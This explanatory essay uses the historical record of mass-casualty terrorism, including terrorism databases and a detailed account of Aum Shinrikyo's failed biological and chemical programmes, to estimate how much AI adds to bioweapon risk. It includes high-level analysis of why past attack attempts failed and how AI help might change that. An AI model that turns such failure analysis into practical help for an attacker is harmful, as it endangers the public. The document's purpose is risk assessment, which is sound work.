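# Using the history of mass-casualty terrorism to estimate the risk of AI misuse

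## What a base rate is and why AI misuse estimates begin with one

Mass-casualty terrorism, meaning attacks intended to kill or injure many people, is rare, and biological or chemical attacks of this kind are rarer still. Analysts estimating how likely somebody is to use artificial intelligence to cause a catastrophe usually start with how often such attacks happened before AI could help, then adjust that figure for what AI changes. Insurers and safety engineers have long estimated the risk of rare disasters in much the same way. The method has an obvious weakness here, because the worst events analysts consider have never happened and the technology whose effect they want to measure is only a few years old.

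A worrying test result makes the need for a starting figure clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such test in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that models by mid-2025 were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas.

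Doubling a very small risk may still leave it very small, and the trial doesn't provide the base rate to double. A grade on a written plan is also not the probability of carrying it out. When Anthropic released a later model in February 2026, it admitted it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift", according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), from the news site Transformer.

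### Base rates, priors and reference classes

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened, per year, per person or per attempt, in a defined record. *Going Viral*, an article on bioterrorism after COVID-19, gives a simple example. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 terrorist events between 1970 and 2019, of which 38 involved biological weapons. That is 0.02 per cent of events, or about three biological events every four years.

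A reference class is the set of past cases that an analyst treats as similar enough to the event in question. Analysts can reasonably draw different classes from the same history, and the choice greatly affects the estimate. Abi Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity practitioners for *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one bioterrorist attack since the 1980s that killed anyone, the 2001 letter attacks in the United States, in which five people died. A narrower class, limited to bioterrorist attacks that killed thousands, contains no cases.

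A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering new evidence, and it usually comes from a base rate. Suppose a commuter's train runs late one day in ten, and the platform is crowded on eight in ten late days but only two in ten punctual ones. This morning it is crowded. Over a hundred days, she would find a crowd on 8 of the 10 late days and 18 of the 90 punctual ones, so the train would be late on 8 of the 26 crowded days. Seeing the crowd should therefore raise her probability of a late train from the base rate of 10 per cent to about 31 per cent.

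On a line where trains run late one day in a hundred, the same crowd raises the probability of a delay from 1 per cent to only about 4, even though it is equally good evidence on both lines. A commuter who ignores the line's record will greatly overestimate the chance of a delay on the second line. Anyone who estimates the risk of a catastrophe from a model's test score alone makes the same mistake.

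### Attempts, success and harm

The simplest formula in this field has three terms:

expected annual harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

"Expected" means the average over many years, most of which may have no harm. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calls the decomposition standard in risk assessment. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the decomposition to compare the danger levels at which different AI companies promise to tighten their safeguards. The paper runs the calculation with and without AI and treats the difference as the harm that AI adds.

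The run without AI gives the baseline risk, the estimated annual probability of the event when attackers have no help from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines the baseline slightly more loosely, allowing attackers to have AI if it gives them negligible benefit. Uplift is how much AI increases an attacker's chance of success compared with other available tools. Its size depends on which tools are used for comparison. Anthropic's planning trial compared Claude with the internet at the time, whereas OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical help, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, uses the tools available in 2021.

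Suppose, hypothetically, that there is one serious attempt every ten years, with a 1 in 100 chance of success and 10,000 deaths if it succeeds. The annual probability of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000, and expected harm is 0.1 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 10 deaths a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, it adds another 10 deaths a year. If serious attempts came only once every thousand years, the same doubling would add 0.1 deaths a year. An evaluator who knew only that AI doubles the chance of success could not tell which of these amounts it adds.

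The historical record contains a fair amount of evidence on how often people attempt mass killing, some on how often they fail, and, for biological weapons, almost none on how much harm a successful attack would do. AI could change any of these three terms. Anterola and colleagues single out the chance of success as the one AI affects most immediately. Kempkey and colleagues think that AI help with planning will probably also raise the number of attempts, because it widens the pool of people capable of trying. They call greater harm per attack only "a realistic possibility", because the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. They state that these judgements are about the direction of change, not its size. The terms also affect one another. If success becomes easier, more people may decide to try, and multiplying the old attempt rate by a new success rate will then underestimate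 the risk.

AI companies use such estimates to decide when a model needs stricter safeguards. Regulators can use them too, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage. Insurers set terrorism premiums using the same inputs, the frequency of attacks and the size of the losses.

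### The dispute over the record

People in this debate agree that biological attacks have been rare, but they disagree about why. Whether the old rate still applies once AI makes an attack easier depends on the reason.

One explanation for the rarity of mass-casualty terrorism is that most people have no wish to take part in it. David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher, gave this answer in an interview with Transformer, where he said that the first thing to ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Dangerous skill has been spreading for decades, but attacks have not followed.

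Terrorists have mostly chosen weapons other than biological ones. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), which Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A failed experiment can expose or destroy a group, so groups keep to what works. Even very violent organisations have supporters, and an epidemic would reach them too. According to Olvera, an attacker can neither time nor aim an epidemic, and AI that helps plan a biological attack also helps with bombs and cyberattacks, so terrorists' ranking of weapons may not change. If lack of interest explains why biological attacks have been rare, the historical rate is still largely useful, because AI makes such attacks easier without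 making terrorists more interested in them.

Amodei argues the opposite. A catastrophe needs motive and ability in the same person, and he suspects that people with one have tended to lack the other. Someone able to start a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined temperament and a great deal to lose. The disturbed loner who does want to kill strangers lacks the skill. A model that could lead an average person through the whole process, correcting errors along the way, would break that pattern, and Amodei writes that the motive to kill as many people as possible "only has to materialize once". The good behaviour of virologists would then be a poor guide to what everyone else might do, so the historical record would no longer apply.

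The dispute is about whether the difficulty of attacks will last, as well as whether motive or difficulty better explains their rarity. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, are sceptics who agree with Amodei that difficulty largely explains why chemical, biological and radiological attacks are rare. Unlike him, they expect it to last because a viable weapon will still demand a great deal of skill. They also recall earlier alarms, about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war of 2003 and about terrorist cyberattacks in 2009. Nobody has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

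Part of the disagreement, then, is about the present state of the barriers, which people can study. Anterola and colleagues judge that the physical and hands-on obstacles remain but are weakening, and they advise treating any reassurance they offer as "a monitored, time-limited assumption". That reading seems safer, because Glazzard and colleagues have good evidence about what terrorists have done with AI so far but much less about what later models will make possible.

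Decades without a mass-casualty biological attack are stronger evidence that the motive is rare if many people could have carried one out. Olvera reports two expert estimates of the number of Americans with the skill and resources to misuse viral genomes: 6,000 to 10,000 in universities alone, and 40 to 70. If the larger figure is near the truth, the lack of attacks is substantial evidence that capable people almost never want one. If the smaller is right, we would expect no attack from so few people even if the motive were a good deal more common than it looks.

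Neither figure covers the people at the centre of Amodei's argument, who have no such skill today. Shootings and vehicle attacks show that some of them want to kill strangers. Amodei says the best objection to his view is that most violent individuals may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and that a disease may not appeal to someone with military fantasies. He finds this a flimsy protection, because ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have been willing to prepare at length. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he worries about a small chance adding up across millions of people and several years.

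The sceptics' case is weakest for cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters and so aren't restrained by the fear of harming them. The CSIS brief concedes that these attackers are the bigger danger. But most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. If AI mainly helps people who are already skilled, it adds few possible attackers, so the historical rate of attempts roughly holds and the main adjustment is to the chance that an attempt succeeds.

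### Why biology dominates and other weapons supply the data

Governments and AI companies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials under the abbreviation CBRN. Most writing on catastrophic AI misuse concerns biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers in July 2025 and found that all of them mentioned biological risk. Anthropic itself is concerned because a virus, unlike weapons with local effects, can spread far beyond its first target, and because cheaper materials and standard equipment have weakened obstacles that used to protect the public without anyone having to act. Amodei adds that defence is slow because detection, vaccination and treatment must be organised across large populations, while a disease spreads on its own.

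The third term in the formula is the harm an attack would cause. If an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people, its expected harm is 100 deaths a year. If the harm is large enough, the product stays high even when the other two terms are tiny, which is why analysts put so much effort into studying an attack that nobody has carried out.

Most attacks in terrorism databases are conventional. The best-known attempt at mass killing by a group with its own scientists was a chemical attack, carried out by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and it killed 14 people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, compared with a huge sample of successful and failed cyberattacks. The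 Global Terrorism Database lists 38 biological attacks, so even the count depends on the source.

Anterola and colleagues found the same imbalance when they applied the three-term formula to both fields. For cyberattacks, breach reports and test results let an analyst correct wrong estimates. For sophisticated biological attacks, they could observe none of the terms, because there have been effectively no attempts, nobody has seen such an attack succeed from start to finish, and the casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each step, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate casualties from biological attacks.

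Analysts who want a number therefore have to use evidence from related events. They can look to conventional terrorism for a rough idea of how often people set out to kill on a large scale, and to chemical plots for how organisations with money and trained staff perform. For harm, the nearest guide is natural disease, and Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons uses COVID-19 as its benchmark. Each comparison assumes that the cases are alike in the relevant respect. That assumption may not hold for conventional attacks, because if terrorists choose guns and bombs for their dependability, a rate based on those attacks describes people who had already passed over disease as a weapon.

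## Defining the event and counting past attacks

Researchers must define an event before they can count how often it has happened. The same decades of news reports and court files can yield hundreds of cases or none, depending on how many people must die, which weapons and attackers qualify, and whether accidents and failed plots count. The choice of country and period also matters, because attacks have clustered in a few wars and campaigns.

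### Choosing what to count

Published thresholds for the number of victims differ by up to a factor of 2,000. California's SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, models epidemics that cause more than 10,000 excess deaths (deaths above the usual number for the period) within three years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and practised forecasters about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths.

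The September 11 attacks, the deadliest in the history of terrorism, killed almost 3,000 people, well short of the two higher thresholds. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, which is below even California's threshold. No past attack meets a threshold high enough to match the feared event. A lower threshold gives analysts more cases to learn from, but few of them resemble a pandemic.

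Researchers also have to choose which types of attacker to count. Righetti's model covers lone actors, whom he defines as up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. Bruce Ivins, the American anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the letters, fits that definition, but Aum Shinrikyo doesn't because more than five of its members worked on weapons. Righetti chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. He also leaves out state programmes and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so he suggests reading his result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI. His result isn't directly comparable with an estimate that covers every kind of attacker.

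Righetti counts only deliberate attacks, but he also lists several releases that were or may have been accidental, including an anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and, possibly, the influenza that spread from 1977. The Forecasting Research Institute's term, "human-caused" epidemics, is broad enough to include laboratory accidents. If the 1977 influenza came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, it would count as a human-caused epidemic but not a deliberate one. An amateur trying to make a weapon could also release it by mistake, and an analyst needs to decide in advance whether that would count.

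### What the databases contain

The Global Terrorism Database covers terrorism of every kind. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an event is included only if the perpetrators act intentionally, use or threaten violence, and are not agents of a state. The event must also meet two of three further conditions: a political, economic, religious or social goal, an intention to intimidate or coerce people beyond the immediate victims, and civilian targets. Failed attacks are included. *Breaking taboos*, an article on why insurgents seek CBRN weapons, points out that the database is missing most plots that never reached the point of an attempt.

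The database also omits 1993 and ends in 2020, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of START, the University of Maryland terrorism research consortium that maintains it. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index* covers more recent years and draws on more than 66,000 incidents, but those begin in January 2007, too late to include the anthrax letters or Aum Shinrikyo's attack in Tokyo.

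*Going Viral* reports 38 biological events in the Global Terrorism Database, but another search of the database for the same years found 33, presumably because it used different settings. Those 33 events caused nine deaths and 806 injuries in total. A difference of five events hardly matters among 200,000 terrorist attacks, but it changes the rate of biological attacks by about 15 per cent.

START built a separate database for CBRN weapons. According to START, most earlier collections treated all sources as equally reliable and made little effort to confirm that an event had happened. The new database begins in 1990 and includes people who plotted or tried to acquire a weapon, as well as those who used one. Including plots and attempted acquisitions raises the count substantially. By 2017 an earlier version held 107 biological incidents, nearly three times as many as the Global Terrorism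 Database lists for a much longer period.

The total has grown as researchers have added new events and found old ones. *Breaking taboos* gives 517 cases for 1990 to 2017, 224 of which involved the use of a weapon. START's own summary, *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), gives 593 for 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Event Database Search* was last updated on 31 December 2024.

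Binder reports that 77 per cent of events involved a chemical agent and 22 per cent a biological one. Only 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts were biological. About half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and can't spread from one victim to the next. Since 2011 the database records no attack or attempt with any other kind of biological agent. So even most of the biological cases involve a different risk from that of an epidemic.

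A much older source is the list of cases compiled by W. Seth Carus, an American specialist in biological weapons. Righetti uses 14 twentieth-century cases from the list in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon. In eight of these, they acquired one. He thinks the resulting rate of 57 per cent is too high for his purposes, partly because successes are easier to observe than failures.

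| Collection | Coverage | Main omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Terrorism Database | Terrorist attacks and attempts of all kinds, 1970–2020 | Most plots that stopped before an attempt; the year 1993 | Over 200,000 events to 2019, of which 33 or 38 biological |
| Maryland CBRN event database | Ideological plots, acquisition efforts and attacks, 1990–2024 | Purely criminal cases; everything before 1990 | 593 events; 284 attacks or attempts, of which 28 biological |
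| Maryland criminal database | Criminal CBRN events, mainly 2014–2023 | Ideological cases; most earlier years | 71 events; 48 attacks or attempts, of which 9 biological |
| Carus's list, as Righetti uses it | Terrorist interest in biological weapons, twentieth century | Later cases; other weapons | 14 cases; 8 acquisitions |

The division between ideological and criminal cases usually gets too little attention. Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci (2014) explained in *When the world's at stake* that START's original CBRN database excluded events with criminal or personal motives. The boundary is blurred in practice, and Binder counts 43 events in the current version that may have been criminal. But the exclusion still removes a lot. Four of the five toxin attacks aimed at US presidents since 2012 are missing because they were plainly criminal.

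If Amodei's disturbed loner has no political cause, he might therefore never appear in the main database. START also keeps records on individual perpetrators, going back to 1932, that include criminals. In these records, Binder found 12 people whose plots each killed at least five, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. This supports Amodei's claim that people with little training sometimes want to kill several others by unusual means. However, their attacks have been small, averaging 17 deaths each.

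### The best-known attacks

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon deliberately infected people with a bacterium, making 751 ill and killing nobody. The cult wanted to keep residents from voting in a local election, so the attack was not an attempt at mass killing. It is the largest biological attack by injuries in the Global Terrorism Database and accounts for more than nine-tenths of the 806 injuries from biological attacks recorded there. A count that starts after 1984 therefore leaves out most of the recorded injuries. The Maryland database starts in 1990, and an earlier version of it lists only 59 injuries from biological events over the following three decades.

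The anthrax letters were very different. Leitenberg (2018), in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*, attributes them to a highly trained researcher at the leading American biodefence facility. The sender's motives remain uncertain, though *Going Viral* suggests that part of the aim was to exploit people's fear of disease. Leitenberg considers the case extremely important for judging what to expect, and complains that few analysts include it when they discuss terrorists. His complaint is reasonable, because the most technically accomplished biological attack on record came from a professional with access to a specialised laboratory. The attack is therefore poor evidence about what a novice could do.

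Islamic State had advantages that no lone actor has, including control of the large Iraqi city of Mosul and a substantial income. In 2015 it became the first non-state group to make a chemical warfare agent since Aum Shinrikyo about two decades earlier, but the agent was of poor quality and the group made only small quantities. Leitenberg reproduces a private tally of 76 alleged chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017. Reported casualties were very low, and he found no reported deaths.

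He also warns that the tally may be substantially inflated, because the reports came from the Syrian government and Islamic State itself, both of which had reasons to exaggerate. Binder's figures give his suspicion some support. They include only 51 chemical, biological or radiological attacks by all groups in Iraq and Syria over 35 years, while the private tally has one and a half times as many by a single group in about three years.

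No non-state actor is known to have deliberately caused an epidemic, and *Going Viral* found no evidence of a successful mass-casualty attack with a contagious agent. The Rajneeshees infected hundreds of people, but the illness did not spread through the wider population. Righetti, citing Tin and colleagues (2022), therefore overstates the case in writing that terrorists have never successfully used an infectious pathogen.

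None of these cases would count in Righetti's model. The Rajneeshees and Islamic State were organisations. The anthrax sender may well have acted alone, but used a disease that doesn't spread easily between people and killed far fewer than 10,000.

### From obtaining a weapon to mass casualties

According to Righetti, the Maryland database records 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. About one in five attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded (26 of 130), and the rate was similar for individuals seeking them (10 of 48). He uses these rates, along with several others, to judge how often a technically capable attacker would overcome practical obstacles such as setting up a laboratory and avoiding detection.

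"Succeeded" here probably means attacked or tried to attack, rather than obtained a weapon. In Binder's summary, the success rate is the share of events that became attacks or attempted attacks. His totals, 284 of 593 for all weapons and 28 of about 132 for biological ones, are so close to Righetti's that Righetti very likely counted successes the same way. If so, the count excludes people who obtained a weapon but never tried to use it, so the share who obtained one could be higher than one in five. It also includes people who attacked with something that didn't work, so the share who obtained an effective weapon could be lower.

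On either reading, a group that succeeds may still be far from causing mass casualties. The weapon still has to work and reach its victims, and in an epidemic the disease must then keep spreading. Many groups failed well before those stages. Al-Qaeda gave its biological work to a man whose experience was in routine medical tests, and Leitenberg reports that the man achieved nothing. An Iraqi insurgent network recruited two chemists, one after the other, to make military chemical agents. Both were incompetent, and American investigators had dismantled the network by June 2004.

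Some successful attacks were not attempts at mass killing. In Binder's figures, all 22 events involving anti-abortion extremists were successful attacks. Many such attacks in the 1990s used foul-smelling chemicals to make clinics unusable. Including them in an overall success rate makes CBRN attackers look more competent but gives no evidence of their ability to kill.

Of the 284 attacks and attempts, Binder knows of 65 (23 per cent, misprinted in his report as 31.3) in which a CBRN agent killed someone. For another 28, public sources don't show how many people the agents killed. The known total over 35 years is 546 deaths and at least 5,845 injuries. A single epidemic at Righetti's threshold would kill more than 18 times as many people as all of these attacks did.

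The number of deaths also depends on definitions. A count from an earlier version of the same database, covering 1990 to 2020, came to 980. Binder counts only deaths caused by the CBRN agents themselves, so the difference may come from attacks that also involved explosives. Iraqi insurgents, for example, added chlorine to truck bombs, but Leitenberg judges that it was ineffective as a chemical weapon in those attacks. Counting everyone killed by such a bomb largely measures the effect of the explosives.

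### Missing and doubtful cases

Databases built from public sources miss attempts that never became public. Police may keep a case quiet, and American state and local departments have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have stopped. Binder's team used only open sources and did not interview investigators. Plotters who gave up early may leave no trace. Attackers are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a conventional plot instead. Binder thinks other conventional attackers may also have considered CBRN weapons first without anyone finding out.

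Righetti uses ricin, a toxin, to show how far the public count of incidents could fall below the true figure. He found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true figure was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as high. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the experts were talking about how many people intend to use ricin, while the public figure counts incidents. Nobody outside government can check the experts' estimate.

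Public sources alone suggest that Righetti's public figure of 0.3 a year is too low. START's criminal database contains 29 biological events, and about 20 of them involved ricin, mostly between 2014 and 2023. The United States accounts for 62 per cent of all events in the database. If its share of the ricin cases is similar, there were about a dozen American cases in roughly a decade, or more than one a year, which is around four times Righetti's figure. But many of these were probably attempts to poison a particular person, so they are weak evidence about how many people want to kill thousands.

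Undetected failures have little effect on the baseline rate of successful attacks. Suppose that people make one serious attempt a year and one in ten succeeds. If the authorities had missed most attempts, there might really be 30 a year, each with a 1 in 300 chance of success. Either way, there is an average of one successful attack a decade. If AI doubled each attacker's chance, there would be two a decade in both cases. But if AI gave every attacker a one in ten chance, the rate would stay at one a decade with one attempt a year and rise to three a year with 30. The number of hidden attempts therefore matters most if AI can bring incompetent attackers up to a common standard.

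This calculation assumes that all successful attacks are known. People would almost certainly notice a large one, but they might not recognise it as an attack. Health officials initially thought the Rajneeshee outbreak was natural, and it was found to be deliberate about a year later, after the cult's leader accused some of his former followers.

Reporting also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of events in Binder's main database and 35 per cent of the individuals in START's perpetrator records. Binder thinks the openness of American courts is the more likely explanation for the second figure. China has 24 events, but its government reported 22 of them in 1998 alone and attributed them all to one group. A country's count may be low only because its authorities don't publish such cases.

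Overcounting is also common. Leitenberg dismisses all the reported al-Qaeda biological plots in Europe as spurious or trivial, although some received wide coverage. An analyst who corrects for missing cases without removing doubtful ones will overestimate the number of attempts.

### One record, three rates

Binder's 35 years of data show how much the definition matters. They contain 593 CBRN events, or about 17 a year, including plots and efforts to acquire a weapon. Only 28 of these, or 0.8 a year, were biological attacks or attempted biological attacks, and none was a deliberate biological attack that killed more than 10,000 people.

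All three counts are correct and useful. The first rate measures interest in unconventional weapons, mostly chemical ones. The second measures how often people get as far as a biological attack, usually a small one with a toxin. Only the third concerns a catastrophe of the size in Righetti's model, and there are no cases from which to calculate an average.

Multiplying numbers based on different definitions leads to errors. For example, multiplying the first analyst's 17 events a year by the one in five success rate for biological agents gives more than three biological attacks a year, about four times the number in the database. That success rate applies to the roughly 132 biological events, or 3.8 a year, and multiplying 3.8 by the rate of 28 in 132 gives the correct 0.8.

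The choice of period can change the answer just as much. Binder finds that the number of CBRN events has generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. An average of 17 a year is therefore too high for recent years, at least for publicly known cases. At least 43 per cent of all attacks took place during an active insurgency, and every attack since 2021 was in Ukraine or Russia. Someone estimating the risk from lone actors in peaceful countries would have to discard much of the record, including most of its recent attacks.

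## Reading the failures of Aum Shinrikyo

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, identified the Japanese cult as the only group that had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. The cult's attempts failed, and it then killed people with nerve gas. Analysts have no richer case for estimating how likely a serious attempt is to succeed, and they draw opposite lessons from it.

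Much of the detail comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues, who interviewed former senior members of the cult, some of them on death row. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published their study in 2011 and a second edition in 2012. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these members closely about biology before, because the Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical programme, which had caused casualties. The man who ran the biological work refused to talk to Danzig's team, so parts of the story remain guesswork.

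### What the cult had and what it did

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind acupuncturist, founded Aum Shinrikyo as a Tokyo yoga school in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, plus a large following in Russia. A US Senate study put its resources at more than $1 billion, though other estimates start at $300 million. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, traces the money to new members who signed over their property and to tax exemptions for recognised religions, and the talent to recruiters who went after promising young scientists at Japan's leading institutes.

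The police mostly left Aum Shinrikyo alone. Japan had persecuted religious groups before 1945, and afterwards its officials were reluctant to interfere with them. Parents of under-age members and people living near the compounds complained, and there were signs that the cult was involved in murder. In 1989 its members killed a follower who wanted to leave, then a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son.

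Asahara first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, later that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. That year its members released what they believed was a bacterial toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. One member had fallen into a vat of the material and nearly drowned, but showed no symptoms of poisoning.

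In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult took this as a sign of a coming raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and released the product in Tokyo in 1993. Neighbours complained about the smell. The police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The material was harmless, and another attempt with the toxin also failed. As far as anyone can tell, the biological programme injured nobody outside the cult.

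The chemical programme had run alongside the biological one and gradually replaced it. In March 1994 members tried to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin, a nerve agent, but their equipment malfunctioned and contaminated them. In June they attacked three judges in the city of Matsumoto who were expected to rule against the cult in a land dispute. The judges survived, but seven other people died and 600 were injured. On 20 March 1995 the cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Zanders counts 13 deaths, and a victim who died in 2020 brought the toll to 14.

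Estimates of the number injured in Tokyo range from 1,039, in the glossary published with Bleek's report, to more than 5,500, in Zanders. Adding those injured in Matsumoto to the higher figure gives about 6,100, which is more than the minimum of 5,845 that Binder reports for all CBRN attacks since 1990 in START's Maryland database. START must therefore count the Tokyo injuries more strictly than Zanders does, so combining figures from the two sources would produce inconsistent totals.

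### Why the programme failed, and whether advice would have helped

Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that several things went wrong and any one of them might have been enough to cause it. Some of those problems came from ignorance, which a good adviser can correct, while others came from the kind of organisation Aum was.

The most obvious problem was a lack of practical skill. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had studied veterinary medicine and then viruses, but the cult chose to work with bacteria. Other organisms contaminated its cultures. An adviser could have warned Endo that his training didn't fit the task and perhaps helped him recognise what had gone wrong, but it is much less certain that anybody could have taught him the missing skill in words.

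Poor choice of personnel made this worse. The cult selected people for the weapons programmes partly for their devotion, and Zanders blames its reliance on unskilled members for accidents and leaks. The people who developed the weapons also planned and carried out the attacks, although they had no experience of such work. Advising Asahara to appoint better people would have achieved little, because he needed people he could trust with a crime, and any outside expert might have informed on the cult. AI might therefore matter more as a substitute for experts than as a source of advice about hiring them. A few loyal amateurs with AI help would have less reason to recruit an outsider, although the company running the model might notice what they were asking.

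Secrecy and internal politics caused problems that better information would hardly have fixed. Leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), and they shelved the weapons work several times for fear of the police. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the nuclear and chemical projects, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. The cult searched Nikola Tesla's archive for an earthquake machine and bought land in Australia to look for uranium. Truthful advice is not much use to a leader surrounded by people who tell him what he wants to hear. But a lone actor has no flattering subordinates or rival departments, so this part of Aum's record is a poor guide to how he would fare.

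The cult was also in a hurry. It went into large-scale production without evidence that it had anything dangerous, and it released material that had shown no clear effect. Advice would have been easiest to give here, since it takes no manual skill to tell someone that a project isn't working. But with such advice, the cult might only have learned of its failure sooner. Asahara's whims and the fear of a raid also contributed to its haste, and advice could not have removed either.

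Finally, luck mattered more for the chemical attacks than for the biological ones. Equipment broke down and the wind carried material away from its targets, but better luck would not have made harmless biological material dangerous. The cult also had some good luck, as the police held samples of its anthrax for almost two years before the subway attack without stopping the cult. An adviser cannot eliminate chance, but a group that keeps trying has more opportunities to get lucky.

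A group that faces many problems, as Aum did, can gain much more from moderate help with all of them than from the complete removal of one. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack has four stages and a group has a 1 in 4 chance of getting through each. It will succeed about once in 256 attempts. If AI removes one stage entirely, the chance of success rises to 1 in 64. If AI instead raises the chance of getting through each stage to 1 in 2, the chance of success rises to 1 in 16, sixteen times the original figure.

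### Recipes and hands-on skill

Danzig explained the difference between the cult's chemical and biological programmes by the skills each required. In chemistry, he said at the CNAS launch, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe", whereas in biology "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". The study concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists.

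Aum is unusually good evidence for this because its chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, money and paranoia, but only the chemical one produced a working weapon. Some of the gap between them, though, may reflect who ran each one. Danzig's remark about recipes applies to people with the right training, and Endo had the wrong training for bacteria. A cult that had recruited a bacteriologist might have done better.

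Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made the most thorough case that hands-on skill is the main barrier. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares Aum with the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) sets out her argument and several objections to it. The argument centres on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Some of it could be written down, but only after two people have worked together and noticed what one of them was doing differently. The rest cannot be put into words, and newcomers pick it up through long collaboration.

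In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she gives an example from physics. Soviet scientists reported measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western colleagues thought too good to be true. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian physicist visiting a British laboratory showed his hosts that he used grease from his own skin instead of animal fat. Even after seeing this, the British team needed about a year to match his results.

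Her evidence from weapons programmes follows the same pattern. American veterans told her that they needed about two decades to feel they understood their agents well enough to use them as weapons. A Soviet institute staffed by leading virologists took around five years to acquire the specialised skills, with weapons scientists from another institute training them on site. In another Soviet case, a production team received a sample and 400 pages of documentation but made no progress for two years. The original developers then came to help in person, and the work still took three more years.

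Secrecy makes this learning harder. A covert programme divides its staff into compartments, so someone with a problem may never meet the colleague who could solve it, and it promotes the loyal over the competent. Moving can also erode skill, as it did when Aum shifted operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. Ouagrham-Gormley adds that expertise with one organism helps little with another, so a group that gives up on one and tries another, as Aum did in 1992, is nearly back where it started.

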